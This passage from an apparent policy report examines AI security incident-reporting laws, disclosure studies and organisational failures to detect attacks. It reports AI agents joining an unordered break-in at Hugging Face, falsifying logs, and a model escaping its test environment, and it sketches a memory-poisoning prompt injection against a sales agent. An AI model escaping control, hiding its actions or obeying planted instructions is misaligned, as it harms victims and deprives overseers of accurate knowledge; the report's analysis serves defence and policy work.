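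The hardest requirement to meet is a material increase in catastrophic risk. California's definition of catastrophic risk mentions autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. But the risk must be of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with no injuries and little financial loss far removed from that. One could argue that the law concerns what an incident shows about the future, and that hundreds of agents joining an attack nobody ordered shows a great deal. But as Arnold and Llerena note, most improvements in AI capability also raise the potential consequences of what agents do, so a developer would need a way to tell a material increase from an ordinary one, and the law does not provide it.

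Arnold and Llerena concluded that the duty was unclear, but Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the same hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so the evidence of falsified logs was not yet public. This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's criticism that deciding whether an incident is reportable can require the information that a report is supposed to provide.

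New York and Illinois will use the same definition from January, so a repeat of the breach would raise the same doubts there.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not apply, because agents taking a hacking test are not a high-risk system. Commentators disagree about whether Article 55 applies. Fischer and Presta say the breach arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident, because it caused none of the listed harms. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the breach but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

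OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as the first real test of the rules. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the investigation also covers Anthropic, and lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

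An uncertain legal duty may still have made OpenAI more willing to report, but the company did not formally report every incident. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

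The older American rules add almost no further duty to report. Data-breach laws would have required a report only from Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered, and only if the agents had exposed the kind of personal information those laws cover. The SEC's rule applies only to public companies, and Hugging Face is a privately held start-up. American law therefore probably did not require OpenAI to tell any authority.

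### Applying the duties to a leaked price list

Most organisations that use AI are very different from OpenAI. Suppose an office furniture maker has an AI agent that answers sales enquiries and prepares quotes. A rival sends an enquiry with hidden instructions, and the agent replies with the company's confidential price list and the largest discount it may offer. The leak contains no personal data. If the loss counts as harm to property, this is an AI security incident by the definition in the first section, because an outsider has compromised the agent and obtained confidential information.

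None of the duties in the table is likely to apply:

- Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems. Answering sales enquiries is not a high-risk use, and the furniture company is a deployer rather than a provider. Even for a high-risk system, a leaked price list would hardly be serious harm to property.
- Article 55 covers the developer of the underlying model, if that model is powerful enough. The developer probably knows nothing about the leak, which in any case causes none of the four harms.
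- The state laws cover frontier developers. If the agent runs on a frontier model, the model's developer still has nothing to report, because nobody stole the weights or suffered an injury. The deception category does not fit either: here an outsider deceived the model, whereas the laws concern a model that deceives its developer.
- The SEC's rule would apply only if the company were public and judged the leak material to its investors.
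- Data-breach laws and the privacy rules for healthcare and finance do not apply, because the leak exposed no personal information.

The company could still have a duty under a contract, for example to its insurer. Otherwise it can fix the agent and tell nobody.

The online retailer in the first section may have had to report the same kind of attack, because it lost its customers' records. The only difference is what the agent happened to have access to.

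### How wide the duties should be

The case for a narrow duty to report is that it costs companies less and keeps officials from being overwhelmed by trivial reports. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to collect a report of every security breach at an AI developer. The legislature's findings mention the aim of not burdening smaller companies. If every company reported every prompt injection, an agency would need a large staff to find the few that mattered. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar burden inside AI companies, where people have to sort through large numbers of automated alerts.

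Badly designed reporting duties can also do harm. Arnold and Llerena, who favour wider reporting, acknowledge that a rushed report can take time away from containing an incident. They also warn that a company has a reason to assess fewer risks if it must report only what its risk assessments reveal and the law sets no minimum for those assessments.

These objections are much stronger for ordinary companies than for frontier developers. There are few frontier developers, they have large staffs, and a report under the state laws can be a few sentences long. Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty this light could cover far more events, with the narrow categories kept for more demanding disclosures. There are a great many ordinary companies, and a furniture company, for example, may have nobody who can write even a short report.

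*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, argues for wider duties on frontier developers. It points out that several jurisdictions already require reports, yet the public learned of the recent incidents only from researchers, victims, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. The public would not have seen reports to the states, which are confidential, so this does not in itself prove a gap. The brief also cites California's conclusion about Hugging Face, which is stronger evidence.

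GovAI wants the duty to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. In the American states, covering near misses would probably make more difference. California's law already covers internal use in principle, since its reporting form has to record whether an incident involved it, but incidents must reach a certain level of harm or risk before companies have to report them. According to KQED, OpenAI disclosed in July that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A law that covered internal use but kept today's thresholds would still not require OpenAI to report that escape if it caused no serious harm.

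The brief also calls for independent investigations of the more serious events, better ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it, and rules on which data developers must preserve. It proposes trial safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports, and follow-up to make sure developers fix the causes and share the lessons.

Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if no harm followed. This rule would almost certainly cover the Hugging Face breach. But companies would have to guess what others would find informative, which is partly why Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have the power to write detailed rules and investigate.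 To limit the burden on companies, they suggest periodic reports for most events and a brief initial notice where a full report would interfere with repairs.

In August, OpenAI also urged California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The commentator Goryachev writes that OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Both measures might help developers notice more incidents, but neither would by itself expand the list of incidents they must report. Merken and Scarcella write that a bill pending in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

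These proposals all concern companies that develop AI, so the furniture company would still have no duty to report even if legislators adopted every one of them.

### What is left to choice

Under the laws now in force and those that take effect in January 2027, these decisions are largely left to the organisation that finds the incident:

- Whether an ordinary company reports an attack on its AI agent, if the attack exposes no protected personal data and does not matter to investors.
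- Whether a frontier developer tells an American authority that its agent has broken into another organisation, if nobody is hurt and the event does not clearly show a catastrophic risk. In the EU this duty is disputed.
- Whether a frontier developer reports the theft of a model's weights to a US state, if no injury or catastrophe follows.
- Whether a developer reports to a US state any incident involving a model below the computing threshold.
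- Whether the provider of a high-risk system in the EU reports an attack that causes none of the four listed harms and, probably, whether it reports any incident under Article 73 before December 2027.
- Whether anyone reports a near miss. The main exception is deception by a frontier model that meets the states' test.
- Whether a developer tells an organisation that an agent has entered its systems. The AI laws require reports to authorities, not to victims.
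- Whether a company that uses an ordinary AI agent warns the vendor, the model's developer or other users about a weakness.
- Whether the public hears about an incident, unless the SEC's rule applies.

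## How much is reported without a legal duty

Nobody knows what share of AI security incidents organisations report when the law does not require it, because nobody knows how many such incidents happen, and researchers have only partial counts of those reported. Researchers have measured easier things instead: how many incidents reach public databases, how many appear in companies' financial filings, how many AI vendors have a way to receive reports from outsiders, and what the largest developers have promised.

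### What the incident databases contain

Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws as they stood in July 2026. One of the smallest is a set of 32 incidents that Grosse and colleagues published in 2024.

| Collection | Entries | Includes AI security? | Where the entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Over 16,600 | Yes | Media, research papers |
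| Huntr | Over 2,300 | No, other security only | Registered users |
| AI Risk Database | Over 2,000 | Yes, and nothing else | Registered users |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Over 1,500 | Yes | Media, research papers |
| AI Incident Database | Over 1,500 | Yes | Media, research papers |
| Deepfake database | 200 | No | Media |
| LVEs (weaknesses in language models) | 136 | Yes | Media, research papers, registered users |
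| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Yes | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE case studies | 31 | Yes | Media, research papers |

The entries total more than 24,000, but about two-thirds are in the OECD's monitor, which groups news stories about AI, including stories about dangers that have not yet harmed anyone. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the monitor with two other databases, kept only events in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm, and merged duplicates. This left 6,129 incidents from the monitor.

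Few of these databases are much use for studying security. Seven of the nine include some AI security incidents, but only the AI Risk Database is limited to them. The other six mix them with events such as biased decisions and deepfake scams, which usually involve no attack on an AI system. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports that most public incidents involving AI vendors concern harmful or false content rather than technical attacks.

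Organisations supply very little of this material about themselves. Six of the nine collections draw on the media. Huntr (a bug bounty platform, which pays outsiders who find flaws) and the AI Risk Database take submissions from registered users. Their entries are problems that others can reproduce, so the two are closer to catalogues of vulnerabilities than to records of what happened to a particular company.

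Two years on, the collection by Grosse and colleagues is still the only one of the nine built on anonymous reports. It includes cases in which someone reverse-engineered an existing model, which a victim has little reason to announce. Anonymity makes it easier to describe such an event but prevents anyone else from checking the details. The researchers gathered 32 cases, but this count doesn't show how common such cases are.

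### Who files the entries

Anyone may submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, but few people do. When Agarwal and Nene downloaded its records in May 2024 for *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), it held 657 incidents. Four named people had filed about half of them, and anonymous submitters another 15%. Some of the anonymous submitters may have been insiders, but the articles behind the entries came mostly from newspapers and technology sites such as *The Guardian* and *The Verge*. Submitting is voluntary and brings no reward, which Agarwal and Nene think may lead to under-reporting.

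These figures are old, and the database has more than doubled in size since, but they still affect how its growth should be interpreted. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The rise could mean that AI caused more harm, that journalists covered it more closely or that a few volunteers had more time. It is not evidence that companies have become more open. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents that also recorded who disclosed them, found that AI developers and users both reported too little.

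### Incidents in company filings

Listed companies have to tell investors about important risks as well as important events. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of more than 30,000 SEC filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the mentions were generic.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested whether companies also mention the incidents that have actually happened to them. They started with a copy of the AI Incident Database from July 2026 and matched 307 incidents to 21 companies listed in the United States. Then they searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the twelve months after the incident, and sorted the results by the most specific thing they found:

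| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language fit both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases.

The few incidents that appeared in the filings had mostly cost the company money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car business. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI appeared, even indirectly through a lawsuit.

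Chincholikar and Chawla fixed their method before the final analysis. To check it, they read every relevant filing in full for 40 incidents that seemed to be missing from the filings, and found nothing they had overlooked. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three-quarters of the incidents, but leaving out the five companies with the most incidents changed the result only slightly. The distinction between mentioning an incident and mentioning its legal consequences was less reliable. On review they reclassified one case, which raises the first count from four to five.

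The study is weaker evidence of secrecy than its headline figure suggests. Every incident in it was already public, so a company that left one out of its filings was not hiding it. The search also excluded press releases, company blogs and earnings calls. Chincholikar and Chawla did not judge whether any company had broken the law. The study is also not mainly about security, since none of its nine families of harms is dedicated to security breaches.

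### Warnings about risks

Allmendinger and colleagues instead used the same kind of filings to check whether companies had warned investors about the type of risk that later caused an incident. They sorted incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, including security vulnerabilities. A company that had warned about security weaknesses in its AI products would therefore count as having warned of a later prompt injection, even if it never mentioned the attack.

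The study found 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed reports both before and after. In half of these, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved either before the incident or in its next filing. It disclosed the risk both times in 44.5% of cases and only afterwards in 5.2%. The company reported the incident itself in a filing in only 33 cases (1.7%).

Security vulnerabilities were among the six types of problem that companies warned about most often. For a wider group that also includes unreliable systems and false outputs, the share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26.

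However, warning about a risk is much easier than admitting an incident. In its annual report of January 2026, Meta warned that "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" might occur. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta added AI agents to its warnings without acknowledging that such problems had already occurred. Companies that had warned about a risk before an incident usually left the warning unchanged afterwards or revised it only in general terms.

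The study also found that companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents involving AI systems they provided, but in only 24% of those involving systems they only used. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies that only use AI may rely on general warnings about defective products. If these companies rarely think of AI failures as a separate risk, they are also unlikely to have a procedure for reporting them.

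Two language models did most of the coding, and the main one agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. Matching by type favors companies, so half is an upper limit on how much the filings cover. The sample of companies also leaves out some of the most relevant ones. About three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents in the combined databases involved no company registered with the SEC, and OpenAI, which is not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

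The two studies found similar shares of incidents that companies reported themselves, 1.3% and 1.7%. Both draw on the AI Incident Database and the same regulator's filings, so they do not independently confirm each other.

### Whether vendors can receive a report

A company that uses an AI product may want to report an attack only to the vendor. Piao and colleagues examined whether vendors offer a way to report problems to them, at least for flaws. They took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each company's vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw and which flaws the company will consider.

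They found that 36% of the vendors had no public channel for such reports. Only 18% mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. The rest with a channel either covered only traditional software flaws or did not clearly say what they covered. Differences between kinds of vendor were large:

- Among companies that provide AI models, 8% had no channel and 48% addressed AI explicitly.
- Among companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

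A vendor that has a reporting channel may still not treat a report as a security matter. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, the technique used against the online retailer's agent in the first section, ten accepted reports of it and four excluded them. Only three of 11 policies accepted reports of jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its own safety rules. Google argued that jailbreaking affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Other vendors excluded AI reports because the behaviour was expected or had no clear effect on security.

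These figures describe vendors' policies and don't measure how many reports vendors receive. A vendor may receive no reports despite having an excellent policy, or may hear about attacks through its customer support desk without having a policy at all. Ten vendors ran private programmes whose terms Piao and colleagues could not see. The policies were also changing quickly, with at least 20 companies updating their terms on AI in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. The sample excludes companies that merely put an AI chatbot on their websites, so the figures don't cover how a shop or furniture maker would respond to someone who found a flaw in its AI agent.

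### What the largest developers have promised

The best regular record of developers' commitments is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. One of the 37 indicators covers reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. The experts graded it only as part of a group of ten indicators called information sharing, for which Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and the other five a D or D-.

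The grades are a weak guide to incident reporting because they also cover publishing the instructions given to a model, signing voluntary pledges and supporting safety laws. A company could get a B without any plan for reporting a break-in.

In the previous edition, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American developers it examined: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For the three Chinese developers, it cited national rules that require reports about illegal content. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones, and Google aimed to share information if a model reached a dangerous level of capability. Both commitments concern a model's capabilities rather than incidents.

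Some developers did regularly publish reports about other people's misconduct. OpenAI issued eight between February 2024 and October 2025, and Anthropic issued two in 2025. The reports describe how criminals, propagandists and state-backed groups had used the companies' products and how the companies had stopped them. They show that developers can keep up regular voluntary reporting for years. But they mostly describe successes, so they are poor evidence that a developer would be as open about its own failures.

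The Future of Life Institute could record only what it found in public documents or what companies told it. OpenAI told its survey that it had plans for responding to AI safety incidents, with criteria for escalating them, but the plans it described concerned its internal response. The evidence for the 2026 edition ends just before the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Those cases showed that developers without a published framework may still disclose a great deal under pressure. If they published a framework now, that would not prove they would disclose as much without that pressure.

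### The missing denominator

It is tempting to take the 33 self-reported incidents out of 1,901 and conclude that companies report about 2% of what goes wrong. There are several reasons not to:

- The 1,901 incidents had all attracted attention. An attack that a company kept secret is missing from the total, which makes the figure too high.
- The 33 reports are only those in SEC filings. A company that published a detailed account on its website counts as silent, which makes the figure too low.
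- Private reports do not count at all. A retailer that told its vendor, its insurer and every affected customer would look the same as one that told nobody.
- Most of the incidents were not security incidents.

Nobody knows how far these errors offset each other, so the true rate for AI security incidents could be well above or well below 2%. It probably also differs between recipients.

The reporting rate also depends on the denominator. Dividing reports by the incidents that organisations noticed measures their willingness to report. Dividing by all incidents, noticed or not, shows how much of the problem remains hidden. Suppose attackers compromise 100 companies' agents, 20 of the companies notice and ten tell their vendor. Half of the companies that noticed reported it, but the vendor knows about only a tenth of the attacks. Persuading the other ten to report would double the number of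 reports. Better monitoring could increase it much more, even if companies became no more willing to report.

### How to estimate a reporting rate

The most direct method would be an anonymous survey asking a random sample of organisations how many AI security incidents they had noticed in the past year and whom they had told. The main difficulty is that incidents may be rare among ordinary companies. If one company in 50 had noticed an incident, a survey of 1,000 companies would find about 20. If five of those had made a report, the estimated reporting rate would be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 49%. Companies that had suffered an attack might also be less willing to answer, and all respondents would need to use the same definition of an incident.

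A survey can count only the incidents that organisations noticed. To find the rest, an auditor could examine a random sample of an AI system's logs, count the incidents and check how many the organisation had reported. OpenAI's search of its past training and evaluation runs, which uncovered the Medicare breach, shows that a developer can search on a large scale. An outside auditor would need access to the logs, and a company that keeps poor logs would appear to have few incidents.

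Another method, known as capture–recapture, uses two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Suppose a vendor's support desk knows of 60 attacks on its customers' agents, an insurer that covers the same customers has 40 claims, and 12 attacks appear on both lists. The insurer has therefore seen 12 of the vendor's 60, or a fifth. If it sees a fifth of all attacks, its 40 claims imply a total of about 200:

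60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

If ten of the customers had told the public, the rate of public reporting would be 5%.

The method works only if appearing on one list does not make an attack more likely to appear on the other. If the customers who contact the vendor are also the ones who make insurance claims, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The existing databases are far from meeting this condition, because they rely on much of the same press coverage. Comparing them might show how many publicised incidents each had missed, but would not reveal incidents that no journalist heard about.

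New legal duties will give researchers another chance to measure how much goes unreported without them. Chincholikar and Chawla intend their figures as a baseline for the period before compulsory reporting. If reports jump when a duty takes effect, part of the increase must be incidents that would have gone unreported before, though some of it may come from companies looking harder for incidents. In Europe, the reports will go to authorities that do not have to publish them, so researchers could make this comparison only if the authorities released at least the totals.

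## Why organisations fail to detect, recognise or pass on incidents

Many incidents go unreported even though nobody decided to keep them secret. Before a company can consider disclosure, it needs a record of what happened. Someone then has to notice the problem, recognise it as an attack and tell a person with the authority to report it. If each of these four steps succeeded 80% of the time, only 41% of incidents would reach that person.

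The office furniture maker whose AI agent leaked its price list has no legal duty to report the attack. Suppose that in February a rival sends the agent an enquiry with a hidden instruction to remember that anyone quoting the reference K-12 is an approved dealer. The agent saves this in its memory, the notes it keeps between conversations. In September the rival quotes K-12, and the agent replies with the confidential dealer prices. In October a salesperson loses a large order by a suspiciously small margin and tells the IT helpdesk that the agent may be giving out the wrong prices. A technician finds the false note, deletes it and closes the ticket.

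Nobody at the company has hidden anything, but the agent's vendor and its other customers will never hear about the attack.

### Recording what the agent did

To explain a mistake by a simple AI system, an investigator may need only one input and one output. An agent works through many steps, and the cause of a failure can lie long before the harm. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to work out what a company would have to record. Their list includes these items:

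| Record | What it contains | What it would show in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Everything the model could read at each step | The hidden text in the February enquiry |
| Memory | Everything the agent read from its memory or changed in it | When the agent saved the false note and when it used it |
| Tool calls | The tools the agent used, what it sent them and what came back | That the agent opened the price list and emailed it |
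| Delegation | Who or what started each task, and whose permissions the agent used | Whether the agent had its own access to the price list or borrowed an employee's |
| Autonomy | What the agent was free to do alone, and what it did alone | Whether an employee approved the email |

Some of this evidence is short-lived. A manipulated context may exist only while the agent is running, so a company that does not save it at the time cannot recover it later.

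The delegation record helps establish who or what was at fault. The cause could be the person who started the task, the data the agent received, a malicious tool, a garbled message between two agents or the way the company set the system up. Sometimes every component works as designed and only the combination fails. Even a complete log can be hard to interpret, because it may show only that an agent clicked on a certain part of a web page, when the investigator needs to know that it pressed "approve".

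The list is preliminary and based on expert opinion. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which items should be compulsory and how much data on activity before and after an incident a company needs to keep.

### Logs that expire or leak

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act will require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but it does not specify that the logs must cover tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may also pass before anyone recognises an attack that built up gradually. The furniture maker's agent is not a high-risk system, so the company can choose how long to keep its logs. If it chose six months, it would have deleted the log of the February enquiry by August, two months before anyone looked.

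Delays of this length are normal in ordinary cybersecurity. *Security Incident Recognition and Reporting (SIRR)* (Grispos, Glisson and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2016 estimate that companies took 201 days on average, more than six months, to identify a data breach. The estimate is old, and an average does not show how many cases took longer.

Keeping full logs has risks too. The furniture maker's logs would contain customers' messages, the price list and perhaps the credentials its agent uses to log in to other systems. Data-protection law also limits how much personal information a company may keep.

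Reports can also leak secrets. The experts described an attacker who breaks into a system purely to trigger a mandatory report that will reveal the owner's confidential information. Publishing only totals or averages does not fully solve the problem. If an authority publishes the average loss from four reports, and a competitor fabricated three of them, the competitor can work out the loss in the fourth.

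Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the smaller part it should disclose, though they do not settle what that part should include. For standard reports, they recommend fixed categories instead of free text. The categories have to be fairly broad, because a rare combination of answers can identify a company that has not given its name.

### Noticing that something is wrong

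In September the furniture maker's agent opened a file and sent an email. It had permission to do both, so ordinary security software would have been unlikely to raise an alarm. Pustozerova and colleagues list automatically detecting agent incidents as an open research problem. Bieringer and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to monitor AI systems to catch the most attacks with limited resources.

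Companies depend heavily on people noticing incidents. Grispos and colleagues review earlier studies in which staff reported most security incidents by telephone, email or word of mouth. In one case, this happened despite automated monitoring. One suggested reason is that the monitoring systems raised too many false alarms.

People notice consequences more easily than causes. The salesperson became suspicious only because the rival's price was just below the company's. If the rival had undercut the company by a wider margin, nobody would have had reason to check the agent.

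Companies with far more resources can be slow too, as OpenAI was before the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic was after its model's false police tip.

### Incidents under other names

By October the furniture maker did have a record of the incident, a helpdesk ticket about wrong prices. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, calls such records "incident analogues" and gives user complaints, bug reports and notes about model flaws as examples. Many companies collect them without calling anything an incident or a harm.

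One reason staff call an incident a bug is legal caution, since a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. But they may also think it is a bug, and an outsider who sees only the ticket cannot tell which reason applies.

AI systems make so many ordinary mistakes that an attack can easily pass for one of them. For example, Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, class a phone company's spam filter accidentally blocking legitimate messages as a problem of fairness and service quality rather than a security breach. Customers would make the same complaint if an attacker had tampered with the filter.

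*When it comes to AI incidents*, which McGregor and the security researcher Kathrin Grosse wrote for the OECD, gives a similar example. A security camera may fail to recognise people because its developer built it badly, or because intruders altered their appearance to fool it. McGregor and Grosse want organisations to have a clear way to reclassify a safety incident as a security incident, because it is often uncertain at first whether a failure reveals a weakness that someone could exploit.

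In hospitals, too, many problems with computer systems go unreported because they are ambiguous, keep recurring or have no immediate consequences, according to *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible*. Clinicians may put up with the frustration or extra work without thinking of it as a safety matter.

Employees may also fail to report an attack because it looks minor. *Predictors of employees' cyber incident reporting intention* (2026) found that when people considered an incident less serious, they were less sure how to report it and less inclined to do so. The study measured intentions rather than behaviour. An email containing the wrong price list, for example, looks trivial to anyone who does not know that a rival arranged the mistake.

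Searching old tickets for missed attacks takes little effort, but the tickets usually describe only symptoms. The furniture maker's ticket records the wrong prices but not the hidden instruction. The technician destroyed the best remaining evidence by deleting the note.

### Describing the incident

Once someone suspects an attack, the company has to describe it in a way that others can use. Bieringer and colleagues designed their taxonomy, in effect a structured reporting form, for this purpose. In 2024 they asked twelve practitioners what such a form should contain. The result has two linked records:

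- **Vulnerability:** the model and its version, its intended use, where its data, weights and code came from, and what kind of attack works on it.
- **Incident:** how the company was using the system, who had access to its parts, which defences were in place, what the attacker wanted, what harm followed and whether other systems could be affected.

Both records begin with basic details such as the date and the reporter, who may remain anonymous, and both have room for an appendix.

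To see whether different people would fill in the form the same way, three of its designers applied it to five incidents from existing databases. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels the coders share by the number of different labels they used. For example, two coders who each pick four labels and share three of them score 0.6. Agreement on the five incidents ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 and averaged 0.71. When Bieringer and colleagues tried ChatGPT, its agreement with human coders was only about 0.55.

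The human scores are good for such an open-ended form, but the test was small and the coders knew the form well. A technician filling it in for the first time would probably do worse. The coders disagreed most about harm. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other systems, which is what the vendor's other customers would most need to know.

Practitioners who saw an early version complained that it was bureaucratic. It asked for information that the reporter might not have or that the company might not want to share. The furniture maker, for example, probably does not know where the model's training data came from. Bieringer and colleagues reply that companies can leave questions out, but they have not determined which questions are essential.

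In late 2025 ETSI chose the taxonomy as the basis for a standard on exchanging security information. In March 2026 it published the first two parts of its incident-reporting standard. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets up a shared directory of databases, specifications and other resources, and *Part 2* (2026) defines a general incident record, based on the OECD's model, in which most fields are optional. A third part will cover security and is the natural place for the taxonomy. The responsible committee's web page, *TC SAI*, lists the first two parts but not the third.

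The taxonomy also does not cover AI agents yet, although its designers are working on an extension. The furniture maker therefore has no finished standard form for its kind of incident.

This matters to anyone who wants to compare thousands of cases, but it is a poor reason not to warn the vendor, who could learn a great deal from a short email containing the false note and the dates.

### Telling the right person

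There is better evidence on how employees pass on what they notice in ordinary computer security than in AI. In October 2014, Grispos and colleagues surveyed staff at a large financial company and analysed 598 responses. The employees had all received security training.

Only 33% of employees correctly sorted ten described events into security incidents and other problems. But about three-quarters of the wrong or uncertain answers were about harmless events, such as a crashed laptop, and at least 87% of employees recognised each of the six genuine incidents.

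They were much worse at knowing what to do next. If antivirus software detected a virus, company policy was to report it and do nothing else, but only 18% would have reported it first. Half would have called the IT helpdesk and 21% would have unplugged the network cable. When asked whom they would contact first about a security incident, 63% chose their line manager and only 21% the security team.

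Each extra person in the chain can delay the report or drop it. Grispos and colleagues also note that a helpdesk worker may accidentally delete evidence, as the furniture maker's technician did. Their results come from one company more than a decade ago, and a smaller company may have no security team to tell. Responsibility for an AI incident is also less clear than for a virus, since it could fall to the security team, the staff who run the agent or the lawyers.

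Staff may also fail to tell their leaders about incidents. In a survey described in CybersecAsia's *Does your organizational culture frown on reporting of cyber incidents*, 41% of respondents said their leaders had not heard about some attacks. The reasons included fear, forgetfulness and misunderstanding. The figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a trade-press account of a general cybersecurity survey.

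Ebert, Schaltegger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from safety science*, reviewed what cybersecurity could learn from fields with long experience of incident reporting. They found that cybersecurity has too few incident reports, missing reporting channels and uncertainty about what to report. They recommend collecting near misses and weak defences as well as successful attacks. To encourage reports, they favour voluntary systems that are independent, do not punish the reporter and provide feedback.

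The study of employees' intentions supports the advice on punishment. It found that psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without suffering for it, strongly predicted willingness to report. The furniture maker's salesperson is more likely to mention the next odd price if someone explains the first one.

### Between deployer and provider

Even if the furniture maker's owner hears everything the staff know, the weakness may lie in a product that another company built. The furniture maker knows which order it lost but cannot see the cause. The vendor may hold the logs of the agent's tool calls, and the model's developer may hold the model's output, but neither can see that the order was lost.

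The EU AI Act covers part of this gap. As ETSI notes in the first part of its standard, a deployer of a high-risk system that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The furniture maker must rely on its contract instead. ETSI's separate baseline security standard requires developers and operators to have an incident plan, and operators to keep logs. It also recommends that they help affected users and state in their contracts how they will do so. But the standard does not bind a vendor that has not adopted it, and a small customer may have little power to negotiate.

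A message that does leave the company can still get lost. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined had no public channel for reporting flaws. A study of six incidents reported to Finland's national cybersecurity team, cited by Grispos and colleagues, found that response teams neglected reports from outsiders and that people reporting incidents struggled to find the right person to contact. A large AI developer can have the same trouble. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread in an inbox for tip-offs.

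Providers also have to warn deployers. A provider that discovers a flaw needs to know which customers use the affected version and what they use it for. The model and supply-chain details in Bieringer and colleagues' form are meant to help with this.

### What a willing company could fix

The furniture maker could prevent several of these failures at almost no cost. It could name one person to receive any report of odd behaviour by the agent, whether or not staff suspect an attack. It could add a question to its helpdesk form asking whether an outsider might have caused the problem on purpose. It could tell technicians to copy the agent's memory and logs before repairing anything.

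Keeping logs for longer would be cheap too, if the vendor lets the company save them. If the agent handled 500 enquiries a day and each produced 200 kilobytes of text, a year's logs would take up about 37 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. An agent that writes software for hours at a time would produce much more text. Protecting the logs and removing personal data would take more work than storing them.

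Experts also consider preparation cost-effective. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank ways of improving AI security. Shared frameworks and playbooks for responding to incidents came third for cost-effectiveness. Systems for sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The experts ranked projects for the whole field, so the results do not show what a single company would gain. But a shared playbook would save the furniture maker from writing its own.

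Other barriers are beyond the company's control. It cannot buy a dependable detector for hidden instructions, because nobody has built one. It cannot reconstruct what happened inside the vendor's product without the vendor's help, or judge whether the same attack would work on other customers. It also cannot make anyone at the vendor read the warnings it sends.

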